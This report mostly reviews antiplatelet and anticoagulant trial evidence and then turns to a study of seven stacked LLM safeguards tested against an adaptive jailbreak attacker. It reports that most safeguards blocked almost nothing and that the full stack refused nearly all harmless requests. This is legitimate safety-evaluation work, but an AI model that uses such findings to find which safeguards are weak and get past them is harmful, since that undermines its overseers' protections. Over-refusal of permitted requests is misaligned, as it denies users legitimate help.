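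The timing of the events in NEO-MINDSET matters more than the yearly totals. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reports the difference between the groups separately for the first 30 days and the rest of the year.

| Period | Ischemic events per 1,000 without aspirin | Bleeds per 1,000 without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 15 more | 8 fewer |
| Day 30 to 12 months | No difference | 22 fewer |

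On these figures, patients who took aspirin for the first month and then stopped would have avoided the extra ischemic events and still kept nearly three quarters of the reduction in bleeding. The groups are no longer perfectly comparable after day 30, because more of the vulnerable patients in the group without aspirin had already had an event. But that affects only about 15 people in every 1,000, so it can't have changed the result much. In the stroke trials, too, the benefit came early and the risk of bleeding was steady.

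The type of heart attack also seemed to matter. Tavares, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Potent P2Y12 Inhibitor Monotherapy vs DAPT After PCI*, divided the NEO-MINDSET patients into those with STEMI and those with other acute coronary syndromes. Among the 2,119 with STEMI, 8.2% had a main ischemic event without aspirin and 5.2% with both drugs. Among the other 1,291, the figures were 5.1% and 6.0%. Subgroup findings like this often fail to hold up, and a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But this finding is much more believable because the researchers had planned the comparison in advance and PREMIUM, a separate trial that enrolled only people with STEMI, then found harm.

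### Why aspirin seems to matter early

How these results compare with the two predictions depends a lot on when patients stop aspirin. The predicted ratio without aspirin is about 1.23 if the two drugs protect independently and 1 if their protection overlaps completely.

| Trial or analysis | When patients stopped aspirin | P2Y12 inhibitor they continued | Hazard ratio for ischemic events without aspirin |
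|---|---|---|---|
| TWILIGHT | After 3 months | Ticagrelor | 0.99 (0.78 to 1.25) |
| Pooled analysis of six trials | After a median of 78 days | Ticagrelor | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| NEO-MINDSET | Within 4 days | Prasugrel or ticagrelor | 1.28 (0.98 to 1.68) |
| PREMIUM | Before the procedure | Low-dose prasugrel | 1.34 (1.02 to 1.75) |

The results fit complete overlap when patients stopped aspirin after a few months, but fit independence at least as well when patients stopped it at the start or never took it. The predictions are rough because these trials counted deaths from any cause, many of which aspirin can't prevent. The patients also differed. TWILIGHT excluded people with STEMI, and most people in the trials that stopped aspirin later had already got through the riskiest weeks without a serious event.

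The laboratory finding suggested that aspirin is redundant alongside a strong P2Y12 inhibitor. That seems to be true for many patients after the first month or so, but it is not a general rule. Several explanations for the difference are possible, and more than one may be true.

One explanation is that swallowed drugs take time to work. HCPLive (2008) describes a comparison of first doses in which an index of remaining P2Y12 activity was 16% one hour after 60 mg of prasugrel and 8% after two hours, compared with 69% and 56% for clopidogrel. A severe heart attack can considerably slow the absorption of pills, and patients in PREMIUM started with only a third of that prasugrel dose, so some may have had little protection during the procedure. But slow onset should have caused more clots in the new stents, and PREMIUM found no excess of these clots. Slow onset explains the NEO-MINDSET results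 even less well, because patients entered that trial up to four days after arriving at the hospital, when they had already completed their procedures.

The low dose of prasugrel in PREMIUM is a stronger candidate explanation. The laboratory result applies to nearly complete P2Y12 blockade, and 3.75 mg a day may not achieve that in everyone. Where the blockade was partial, aspirin would have added protection, as Kirkby and colleagues found. PREMIUM alone therefore can't refute the laboratory work. The PREMIUM investigators argue that the dose is not the whole explanation, because NEO-MINDSET found a similar excess in another country. About 70% of the NEO-MINDSET patients on one drug took prasugrel and 28% took ticagrelor, according to the British Cardiovascular Society's *NEO-MINDSET*. The investigators' argument is fair, though the overall excess in NEO-MINDSET was uncertain.

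A third possibility is that aspirin protects the rest of the heart's arteries more than it protects the stent. In PREMIUM, stent complications were similar in both groups, while problems elsewhere, including new procedures on other narrowings, were more common without aspirin. People who have had one plaque break open often have other fragile plaques. This possibility would help explain the good results in TARGET-FIRST, whose patients had no important narrowings left untreated. But NEO-MINDSET found three times as many stent clots without aspirin, although there were only 16 in total. Doctors in PREMIUM also knew who was taking aspirin. This might have affected their decisions about further procedures, but it is less likely to have affected the count of heart attacks.

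The laboratory studies suggest another explanation, which may be the best one. In the nine volunteers, aspirin still helped against the highest concentrations of collagen, epinephrine and the thrombin substitute. During a large heart attack, a person has a broken plaque that exposes collagen, a clot that generates thrombin, and high levels of stress hormones. Some weeks later, most of this has subsided, and a strong P2Y12 inhibitor alone may be enough. This would account for the effect of timing and the greater harm in STEMI, but it remains a plausible guess because none of these trials tested it directly.

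Whether the two drugs work independently seems to depend on how strong the P2Y12 inhibitor is and how strongly the patient's arteries are activating the platelets. A trial that measured the drugs' overlap when platelet activation was low would have badly underestimated how much aspirin adds in an emergency.

### How long guidelines advise taking both drugs

After a stent for a heart attack, European and American guidelines both recommend 12 months of aspirin and a P2Y12 inhibitor by default, preferably prasugrel or ticagrelor. The usual course after a stent for stable disease is six months. The advice is different for patients who also need an anticoagulant.

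Both sets of guidelines also allow shorter courses. According to *Antithrombotic Strategies After Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, the 2025 American guideline gives its strongest grade, Class I, to switching to ticagrelor alone after one to three months for people with an acute coronary syndrome who are not at high risk of bleeding. The 2023 European guideline is more cautious. It advises doctors to consider a single drug after three to six months without complications if the patient's risk of another ischemic event is not high, and it advises against cutting back in the first 30 days. For stable patients at high ischemic risk, the switch to ticagrelor alone has only a Class IIb recommendation, which means doctors may consider it.

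The trials since then support the European warning about the first month. Gaku Nakazawa, who led PREMIUM, concluded that patients with STEMI seem to need both drugs for at least a month and that the best duration is still unknown. The one-month figure depends on the 30-day analysis from NEO-MINDSET and on the trials in which people stopped aspirin later and did well. PREMIUM alone can't establish it, because it compared a year of aspirin with none.

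It is much less clear whether one month is better than three. The limbic's *Early aspirin stop lowers bleeding after PCI* reports a comparison across many trials that ranked stopping aspirin in less than a month as the best balance of benefit and harm. But the researchers found no significant differences between the short courses and warned against relying on the ranking. In several further analyses, patients who never took aspirin had more cardiovascular events than those who took both drugs for at least a month. For a patient with a large heart attack and an ordinary risk of bleeding, there is now a fairly strong case for aspirin in the first month, but a weak one for continuing it through the rest of the year if the other drug is ticagrelor.

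## Adding a third drug

Patients who take aspirin and a P2Y12 inhibitor still have heart attacks and strokes, partly because neither drug blocks thrombin. Researchers have therefore tested adding a drug that acts against thrombin. Vorapaxar prevented some heart attacks but caused bleeding inside the skull, while milvexian had no visible effect, good or bad, after an acute coronary syndrome. Other trials enrolled people who already needed an anticoagulant, usually because of an irregular heartbeat. For many of them aspirin is the extra drug, and in one trial people who took it died at a higher rate than those who did not.

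### Vorapaxar and the thrombin receptor

Thrombin activates platelets mainly through a receptor called PAR-1. Aspirin and P2Y12 inhibitors don't interfere with this receptor, as *Anticoagulant and Antiplatelet Therapy in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* points out, so platelets can still respond to thrombin in a patient who takes both. Vorapaxar blocks PAR-1. According to *Overcoming limitations of current antiplatelet drugs*, it doesn't stop thrombin from making fibrin, so there was some reason to hope that wounds would still seal. The results of an early trial were encouraging. Over 60 days, 2 to 4% of patients on vorapaxar had a bleed, depending on the size of their first dose, compared with 3.3% on placebo.

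Two much larger trials followed. *Thrombin-receptor antagonist vorapaxar in acute coronary syndromes* reports on TRACER, which enrolled 12,944 people with the same type of acute coronary syndrome as in CURE. Standard treatment included aspirin and a thienopyridine (the drug family of clopidogrel and prasugrel), according to NEJM Clinician. *Vorapaxar in the Secondary Prevention of Atherothrombotic Events* (Morrow, Braunwald and colleagues, 2012) describes TRA 2P, which enrolled 26,449 people with stable disease. Participants had narrowed leg arteries or had suffered a heart attack or ischemic stroke between two weeks and a year earlier. Merck, which developed vorapaxar, paid for TRA 2P.

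| Outcome | TRACER, placebo | TRACER, vorapaxar | TRA 2P, placebo | TRA 2P, vorapaxar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 16.4% | 14.7% | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Moderate or severe bleeding | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The ischemic rates cover two years in TRACER and three in TRA 2P. TRACER ended early after a safety review. Its main outcome also included urgent artery procedures and hospital stays for poor blood flow to the heart. The benefit on that outcome could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.01). The benefit was clearer in TRA 2P, where vorapaxar reduced cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes by 13% (confidence interval 6 to 20%).

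No large trial has tested vorapaxar alone in such patients, so there is no estimate of its independent effect to compare with these results. But TRA 2P included people who took a thienopyridine and people who didn't. If vorapaxar mostly prevented the same clots as the P2Y12 inhibitor, it should have helped the first group less. Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between the groups. This suggests that blocking a third route to platelet activation can add protection, but the evidence is weak because doctors chose who took a thienopyridine and comparisons between subgroups are imprecise.

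For every 1,000 patients in TRA 2P, vorapaxar prevented about 12 events over three years but caused 17 moderate or severe bleeds. On a planned measure that counted all of these equally, 11.7% of the vorapaxar group and 12.1% of the placebo group had an event, a difference that could easily be chance. On another measure, which counted deaths from any cause and left out moderate bleeds, vorapaxar did slightly better, at 11.9% compared with 12.8%. As in A-CLOSE, the overall judgment depends on how much a moderate bleed matters.

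Vorapaxar prevented some strokes but caused others. In TRA 2P, 44 fewer people had an ischemic stroke on vorapaxar than on placebo (250 versus 294), but only 9 fewer had a stroke of any kind (315 versus 324), because the drug also caused bleeding in the brain.

Most of the danger was in people who had already had a stroke. Among them, 2.4% of those on vorapaxar bled inside the skull, compared with 0.9% on placebo. The trial's safety board recommended in January 2011 that all such patients stop taking the drug. Among everyone else the rates were 0.6% and 0.4%, and vorapaxar prevented about 13 cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 people. The investigators added this analysis only after the board's decision, but prasugrel had shown the same pattern in TRITON-TIMI 38, so the difference between the two groups is probably real. A third drug was a defensible choice for someone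 who had had a heart attack but never a stroke and whose risk of bleeding was low.

### Blocking factor XIa

Anticoagulants act on the chain of clotting factors that leads to thrombin and fibrin, not directly on platelets. In COMPASS, a trial in stable vascular disease, adding a low dose of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban to aspirin prevented cardiovascular events but increased bleeding. Rivaroxaban blocks factor Xa, which acts late in the chain. The European Society of Cardiology's *Oceanic stroke and the evolving role of dual pathway inhibition* explains that factor XIa acts earlier, in one branch of the chain, so blocking it might prevent harmful clots while preserving more of the body's ability to stop bleeding.

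*Oral factor XIa inhibitor milvexian after a recent acute coronary syndrome*, by Gibson and Bahit, gives the reason for trying factor XIa inhibitors such as milvexian in heart patients. People who keep having heart attacks despite antiplatelet drugs may be producing too much thrombin, and these inhibitors reduce thrombin production.

LIBREXIA ACS tested milvexian in 14,194 people in 44 countries who had had an acute coronary syndrome within the past week and had at least two risk factors for another event. Everyone received standard antiplatelet treatment, and half also took 25 mg of milvexian twice a day. The investigators halted the trial in November 2025, after a planned early analysis showed it was unlikely to succeed. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced the full results in August. Over a median of 10 months, 5.4% of patients on milvexian and 5.1% of those on placebo had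 a heart attack or ischemic stroke or died of cardiovascular causes.

The hazard ratio was 1.05, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.21. Even at the favorable end of that interval, milvexian would prevent only about 5 events per 1,000 patients, so the result is good evidence that this dose does little for such people.

The feared increase in major bleeding did not appear either, according to Medical Dialogues' *LIBREXIA ACS* (2026). Fatal bleeding or bleeding inside the skull affected 0.3% of each group. Each group had only about 20 of these most serious bleeds, so the interval for the hazard ratio was wide (0.58 to 1.87). But because they were so rare, even the upper end would mean fewer than 3 extra bleeds per 1,000 patients.

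Blood from patients on milvexian took longer to clot in a standard laboratory test, so the dose was high enough to have some effect. The test can't establish whether that effect was strong enough, so too low a dose remains a possible explanation.

Blocking factor XIa can help some patients. A few months earlier, OCEANIC-STROKE had tested asundexian, another factor XIa inhibitor, in 12,327 people within 72 hours of an ischemic stroke or high-risk warning stroke that did not come from a clot in the heart. Patients took it on top of one or two antiplatelet drugs, according to the American College of Cardiology's *OCEANIC-STROKE* (2026). AJMC's *Asundexian Cuts Recurrent Stroke Risk Without More Bleeding* (2026) reports that asundexian cut ischemic strokes by 26%. On asundexian, 568 people died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 685 on placebo, or about 19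 fewer per 1,000 (NeurologyLive, 2026). Major bleeding occurred in 1.9% of patients on asundexian and 1.7% on placebo, a difference that could be chance (*Asundexian for secondary stroke prevention*, 2026).

This is the best result of any third drug discussed here, and it came from a drug with the same mechanism as the one that failed in LIBREXIA ACS. Clots in heart arteries may depend more on platelets, which the first two drugs already restrain, while more of the clots that cause strokes may depend on thrombin and fibrin. That would fit STARS, in which adding warfarin to aspirin did little for patients with a new stent. But this explanation is a guess, because the two trials used different drugs and many patients in OCEANIC-STROKE took only one antiplatelet drug, which left more for asundexian to prevent. A trial of milvexian after a stroke is under way. If milvexian works there, the type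 of patient would explain the difference between the two results much better than the choice of drug.

### Patients who already take an anticoagulant

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form inside the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants prevent these strokes better than aspirin and a P2Y12 inhibitor do, but the two antiplatelet drugs are better at preventing clots in a stent. Someone with atrial fibrillation and a new stent therefore seems to need all three drugs, which was the standard treatment for years.

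Lopes, Heizer and Aronson (2019), in *Antithrombotic therapy after acute coronary syndrome or PCI in atrial fibrillation*, report on AUGUSTUS, a trial of whether these patients need the aspirin. Its 4,614 participants had atrial fibrillation and a recent acute coronary syndrome or artery procedure, and all were to take a P2Y12 inhibitor, nearly always clopidogrel. The researchers randomly assigned them to six months of aspirin or placebo and, separately, of apixaban or an older anticoagulant such as warfarin. The makers of apixaban paid for the trial.

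The main outcome was a bleed that was major or that needed a clinic visit, medical treatment or a change of drugs. It affected 16.1% of patients on aspirin and 9.0% of those on placebo, so aspirin caused such a bleed in about one in 14 of the patients who took it.

Because AUGUSTUS varied two drugs at once, it also measured how their effects on bleeding combine. Aspirin multiplied the bleeding rate by 2.0 in patients on apixaban and by 1.8 in those on the older anticoagulants, so the two choices acted almost independently. Of the patients on the worst pairing, aspirin with an older anticoagulant, 18.7% bled, compared with 7.3% of those on apixaban without aspirin.

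Aspirin may have prevented a few clots. Eleven patients on aspirin had a clot in a stent, compared with 21 on placebo, and 68 had a heart attack, compared with 84. In all, 6.5% of patients on aspirin died or had an ischemic event, compared with 7.3% on placebo. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but they all favor aspirin. Patients joined the trial about a week after their heart attack or procedure, and an outside cardiologist quoted in TCTMD's *AUGUSTUS* warned that the results don't show that everyone can safely stop aspirin early.

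Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy and safety of an antithrombotic regimen for atrial fibrillation patients*, pooled AUGUSTUS with three similar trials, 10,969 patients in total. Patients who went without aspirin had 42% fewer major bleeds but 23% more heart attacks (confidence interval 1 to 49%). That increase is exactly what independence predicts for removing aspirin. The match is partly luck, given the width of the interval, and in the other three trials many patients who went without aspirin also took a different anticoagulant from the comparison group. Still, these results suggest that aspirin can prevent heart attacks as a third drug, at least in the first months. Deaths were about equal, and for most patients the added bleeding seems to outweigh the benefit.

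EPIDAURUS tested another way to prevent those heart attacks, which was to replace clopidogrel with a stronger drug. Clopidogrel works poorly in some people, as *Dual antithrombotic therapy using potent antiplatelet inhibitors in atrial fibrillation* explains. The patients had atrial fibrillation and had had a heart attack within the past five days. For a month, half took a modern anticoagulant with prasugrel or ticagrelor. The other half took an anticoagulant with clopidogrel, plus aspirin while in the hospital.

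The trial ended after enrolling 602 of the planned 1,474 patients, because its safety board raised concerns. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that over six weeks, bleeds of BARC type 3 or higher were 3.5 times as common with the stronger drugs. The confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 10.85, so the true increase could be much smaller or much larger. The groups did not differ in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths at six weeks or six months. However, a trial this small would miss a benefit like the one prasugrel showed in TRITON-TIMI 38, which had more than 20 times as many patients. EPIDAURUS is a good reason not to use the stronger drugs routinely in these patients, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

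### AQUATIC and the added deaths

About a year after receiving a stent, a patient with atrial fibrillation might take an anticoagulant alone or continue one antiplatelet drug with it. AQUATIC tested the second option in 872 people in France who took a long-term anticoagulant and had a stent more than six months old. All were at high risk of another event because of diabetes, kidney disease or similar problems. Half added 100 mg of aspirin a day and half added a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which.

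*Aspirin in Patients with Chronic Coronary Syndrome Receiving Oral Anticoagulation* (2025) reports that the trial stopped after a median of 2.2 years because more people were dying on aspirin. The table shows the trial's results beside those of AUGUSTUS, which used the same definition of major bleeding.

| Outcome | AUGUSTUS, no aspirin | AUGUSTUS, aspirin | AQUATIC, no aspirin | AQUATIC, aspirin |
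|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischemic outcome | 168 (7.3%) | 149 (6.5%) | 53 (12.1%) | 73 (16.9%) |
| Death from any cause | 79 (3.4%) | 72 (3.1%) | 37 (8.4%) | 58 (13.4%) |
| Major bleeding | 65 (2.9%) | 108 (4.7%) | 15 (3.4%) | 44 (10.2%) |

The ischemic outcome in AUGUSTUS included deaths from any cause, while the one in AQUATIC included only cardiovascular deaths. The AQUATIC outcome also included heart attacks, strokes, clots elsewhere in the body, artery procedures and sudden loss of blood flow to a limb.

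Aspirin tripled major bleeding in AQUATIC. Surprisingly, the events it should prevent also became more common, by about 48 per 1,000 patients (hazard ratio 1.53, confidence interval 1.07 to 2.18). Martine Gilard, who led the trial, told the European Society of Cardiology (2025) that doctors should discourage aspirin use in patients like those in the trial.

*Increased cardiovascular mortality with single antiplatelet therapy in anticoagulation-treated chronic coronary syndrome* (Navarese, Kereiakes and colleagues, 2026) combined AQUATIC with four trials from Japan and South Korea. The 4,964 patients took an anticoagulant either alone or with one antiplatelet drug, usually aspirin.

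| Outcome | Anticoagulant alone | Anticoagulant and one antiplatelet drug |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death | 68 (2.7%) | 94 (3.8%) |
| Major bleeding | 83 (3.3%) | 160 (6.4%) |
| Nonfatal heart attack | 30 (1.2%) | 27 (1.1%) |
| Nonfatal ischemic stroke | 49 (1.9%) | 49 (1.9%) |

The antiplatelet drug had no visible effect on nonfatal heart attacks or strokes. It roughly doubled major bleeding, and cardiovascular deaths were also more common. Navarese and colleagues think further trials are unlikely to change the finding on deaths. That seems too confident. The finding rests on 162 deaths, two of the five trials stopped early because of harm, and the difference in deaths from all causes was not statistically significant.

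### How an extra drug can cause the events it should prevent

These trials compare everyone assigned to the extra drug with everyone who wasn't, whatever happened later. AQUATIC therefore provides randomized evidence that prescribing aspirin did harm overall, but it can't show how. The explanations are mostly inferences from other data.

Most directly, the extra drug can cause the same type of event it is meant to prevent, but by a different mechanism. In TRA 2P, vorapaxar, which was meant to prevent strokes from clots, caused strokes from bleeding. A bleed can also kill a patient before the drug has prevented anything.

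A second explanation is that a bleed leads patients to stop the drugs that were protecting them. *Acute Coronary Syndrome, Antiplatelet Therapy, and Bleeding* describes bleeding as a major reason for unplanned stops in treatment. In *Postbleeding antithrombotic management in cardiovascular patients*, Soulaidopoulos, Leontsinis and colleagues (2026) found 134 people with a major bleed while on anti-clotting drugs in hospitals in and around Athens during five days in 2025. Twenty died in the hospital. Of the other 114, 34 (about 30%) left the hospital without any anti-clotting drug. Similarly, a company could switch off a whole stack of AI safeguards because one of them refused too many legitimate requests.

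In WOEST, a 2013 trial of 573 people on anticoagulants, patients who added aspirin and clopidogrel had more ischemic events and deaths than those who added only clopidogrel. *Bleeding Risk Profile in Patients on Oral Anticoagulation Undergoing Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* mentions the hypothesis that interruptions in the three-drug treatment were partly responsible. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned patients to interrupt their treatment.

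A rough calculation suggests that bleeding and stopped treatment can't explain all the additional deaths in AQUATIC. Aspirin caused about 68 additional major bleeds per 1,000 patients. If 15% of those patients died in the hospital, as in Athens, that would be 10 deaths. If 30% of the others left the hospital with no protection, that would be about 17 people. Even if all 17 died, the total would be 27 deaths, compared with the 50 additional deaths per 1,000 in AQUATIC. The Athens patients were older and frailer, which would make 27 too high, but milder bleeds also lead people to stop treatment, which would make it too low. The pooled results are also a reason to doubt this explanation. If many people had lost their protection, nonfatal heart attacks and ischemic strokes should have increased, unless the antiplatelet drug prevented about as many in everyone else.

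Bleeding might also harm people in less obvious ways. *Duration of dual antiplatelet therapy in acute coronary syndrome* lists inflammation and a rebound in clotting among the proposed mechanisms. However, *Long-term outcomes in high-risk patients with non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* notes that the link between bleeding and later deaths may not be causal.

Trials of treatments that reduce bleeding without weakening protection provide better evidence. In OASIS-5, the anticoagulant fondaparinux prevented clots about as well as enoxaparin but caused fewer major bleeds, and fewer patients died. Reaching the heart through an artery in the wrist instead of the groin also causes less bleeding, and trials have found fewer deaths among patients treated this way. So bleeding probably causes some later deaths, though these trials don't show how many of them happen because treatment was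 stopped.

Chance probably explains part of AQUATIC's result too. Trials that stop early because of a striking difference tend to exaggerate it, and the excess in ischemic events was 20 people. The pooled estimate of 11 extra cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 is likely a better guide to the size of the harm. Even that much harm is hard to justify for a drug with no visible benefit in these patients.

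## Seven safeguards around one language model

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed directly measured how often protections fail on the same cases, which drug trials can only estimate. They tested a stack of seven safeguards and also counted the harmless requests it refused. Yang, who published a related study two months later, found only one earlier measurement of correlated failure inside a stack of AI safeguards, in a previous version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. In this stack, one safeguard provided nearly all the protection against the main attacker, and the other six mostly added false refusals.

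### The safeguards, the models and the requests

The seven safeguards work in quite different ways:

- A likelihood filter blocks a request if part of it is text that the language model finds very improbable, such as a string of random characters.
- A token-anomaly check also looks for odd text, but it uses simple statistics and no AI model.
- A guard classifier, itself a language model with 8 billion parameters, judges both the request and the answer.
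- An early probe reads the model's internal activations near the start of its processing.
- A middle probe does the same about halfway through.
- A refusal-priming prompt is a fixed instruction that makes the model more inclined to refuse.
- A perturbation aggregator makes four copies of the request, changes about a tenth of the characters in each, and returns an answer from the majority: a refusal if most copies led to one, and a full answer otherwise.

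Five of the seven safeguards can block a request. The other two, the refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator, only change how the model answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filter, the anomaly check and the probes so that each would block 1% of ordinary instructions.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their main tests on Vicuna-7B and repeated them on Llama-2-7B, both small, openly available models from 2023. They chose Vicuna because it resists harmful requests only weakly. If attacks almost never succeeded, there would be too few failures to tell whether two safeguards fail together.

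The 100 harmful requests came from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test set that pairs each one with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one asks for a business plan for a fake charity that enriches its owner, and its harmless partner asks about businesses that have illegally misused donations. A safeguard that only reacts to suspicious words will block both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also used 400 harmless requests from *OR-Bench*, a much larger set. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built it by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into safe ones and other models check that the results were safe. The requests in both harmless sets deliberately resemble harmful ones, so false refusal rates on them are much higher than ordinary users would experience.

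The attacker was an automated program that adapted to each defense. It made three separate runs through the 100 harmful requests against each safeguard, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. An attempt counted as successful if another AI model judged the answer harmful.

### Three measures of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can the attacker reach the same harmful topics past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each one if necessary?
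- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How often does the attacker get through the assembled stack?

Suppose the attacker gets the fake-charity plan past the likelihood filter with one prompt and past the guard classifier with another. Each safeguard has then failed on this topic, but each might still block the prompt that beat the other. In that case neither prompt would get past the two together, although the attacker might still find one that does.

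The answers can therefore differ a lot. The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to safeguards that judge the same prompt. A company deploying the stack mainly needs to know which attacks get through every safeguard, which requires testing attacks on the full stack.

### Failures on the same prompt

To compare the safeguards on identical prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one run of attacks on the seven safeguards and the undefended model. They then tested each safeguard and the undefended model on all 800. The undefended model served the same purpose as the placebo group in a drug trial.

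| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Prompts that produced a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% |
| Early probe | 0 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly check | 7 | 72.8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 71.1% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard classifier | 786 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked nothing, so their correlation with each other was exactly 1, as was each one's correlation with having no safeguard at all. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that the two share a serious weakness. The token-anomaly check and the middle probe blocked only slightly more.

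These safeguards can work against simpler attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt in an older attack that reused the same text each time, and the middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they were asked plainly. On Vicuna, neither safeguard blocked any of the prompts that the attacker had adapted to it.

A high block rate can be misleading too. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed without it. Its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. The probe provided very little protection, but a developer who counted only blocked prompts would think it provided a lot.

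### Topic difficulty as a cause of correlation

The results differ when the attacker can prepare a separate prompt for each safeguard. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard classifier, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which suggests substantial shared weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this by comparing separate runs of the attack on the undefended model. The results of two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, which shared weaknesses in safeguards could not explain because there were no safeguards. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above this, a difference well within the variation between runs. So most of the correlation probably comes from the topics, since the attacker can get harmful answers easily on some and hardly at all on others, whatever safeguard is present.

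Engineers studied the same effect decades earlier in backup software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Imagine that separate teams write programs for the same task without communicating. The difficulty of an input is the chance that a program written this way will fail on it. A flight control program, for instance, is more likely to fail during a landing in gusty wind than in level flight. If m is the average difficulty and V is its variance (a measure of how much it differs between inputs), the chance that two programs both fail on a random input is

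m² + V

The first term is the usual product of the failure rates. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In a small invented example, Littlewood and colleagues describe programs that fail on 0.58% of inputs on average. Multiplying the failure rates gives about 0.003% as the share of inputs on which two programs both fail, but the correct figure is 0.37%, more than 100 times as high.

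If two protections are equally difficult to get past on any given input, the correlation between their failures is V / (m(1 − m)), where m is the mean chance of failure across inputs and V is the variance of that chance. The attack on undefended Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time. If it had a 74% chance on every topic, separate runs would have no correlation. If it always succeeded on 74 topics and never on the other 26, the correlation would be 1. The observed correlation of 0.62 suggests that many topics are reliably easy or reliably hard for this attacker, and that success on the rest depends a fair amount on chance.

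Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the contribution of topic difficulty in two ways. When they adjusted for how often the attack succeeded on each topic without any safeguard, the average correlation between the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. They also fitted a statistical model in which the safeguards shared only topic difficulty, and it predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. The remainder might come from shared weaknesses, the way the test set was built, or grading errors. On Llama-2 the first method gave only 34%, so these percentages don't carry over to other models.

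When a developer finds a high correlation, replacing one safeguard with a more unusual one may not help much if the problem is that the model readily answers on certain topics. Training the model to resist on those topics might help more, though this study did not test that.

The guard classifier's correlations with the other safeguards were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values don't establish independence. The guard classifier let through 3% of attacks and the likelihood filter 72%. When two miss rates differ that much, the correlation can't exceed about 0.11, which is what Alotaibi and Ahmed found for this pair. So essentially every topic that got past the guard classifier also got past the filter.

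Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Yet groups of three that used majority voting were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. The main problem in the safeguard stack was instead that most of the layers blocked almost nothing.

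### The assembled stack and its parts

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked six stacks on Vicuna: four pairs of safeguards, the six safeguards other than the guard classifier, and all seven together. They compared each result with a prediction based on the separate tests. The prediction counted a topic as reachable only if the attacker had got past each safeguard in the stack when it was tested alone.

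| Stack | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted from separate tests | Best single safeguard in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Middle probe and early probe | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly check and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| Six safeguards, no guard classifier | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
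| All seven safeguards | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

None of the pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-layer stack beat its best member by 7.4 percentage points, compared with the 17.4 points expected from the separate tests. The confidence intervals for the stack (51 to 62%) and its best member (59 to 70%) overlap, so the true gain could be less than 7.4 points.

Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted that about 14% of attacks would succeed. That is far too low, partly because the calculation counts the model's own resistance six times. The undefended model stops 26% of attacks, and it would still stop 26% with two filters that block nothing in front of it.

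Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between predicted and actual protection to interactions between the safeguards. For the pairs, the attacker's luck seems to be a simpler explanation. Two separate runs against the undefended model would both succeed on about

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

of the topics. Their method would therefore predict that adding two safeguards that do nothing lowers the success rate from 74% to 67%. This false gain of 7 points is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs, which were 7 to 9 points. Requiring success in six separate runs makes the prediction even more optimistic, so luck might also explain the gap for the six-layer stack. Either way, separate tests made the stacks look better than they were, and Alotaibi and Ahmed are right to recommend testing the assembled stack.

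With all seven safeguards, 7 of 300 attacks succeeded, compared with 9 of 300 for the guard classifier alone. This difference is too small to show whether the other six safeguards helped. They could not have added a large absolute benefit against this attacker, because so few attacks succeeded with the guard classifier alone.

### Why the stack refused more than its parts

The false refusals were much easier to detect. The table gives the share of harmless requests that got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked them or the model refused.

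| Safeguard or stack | 100 matched requests | 400 requests from the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly check | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard classifier | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
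| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

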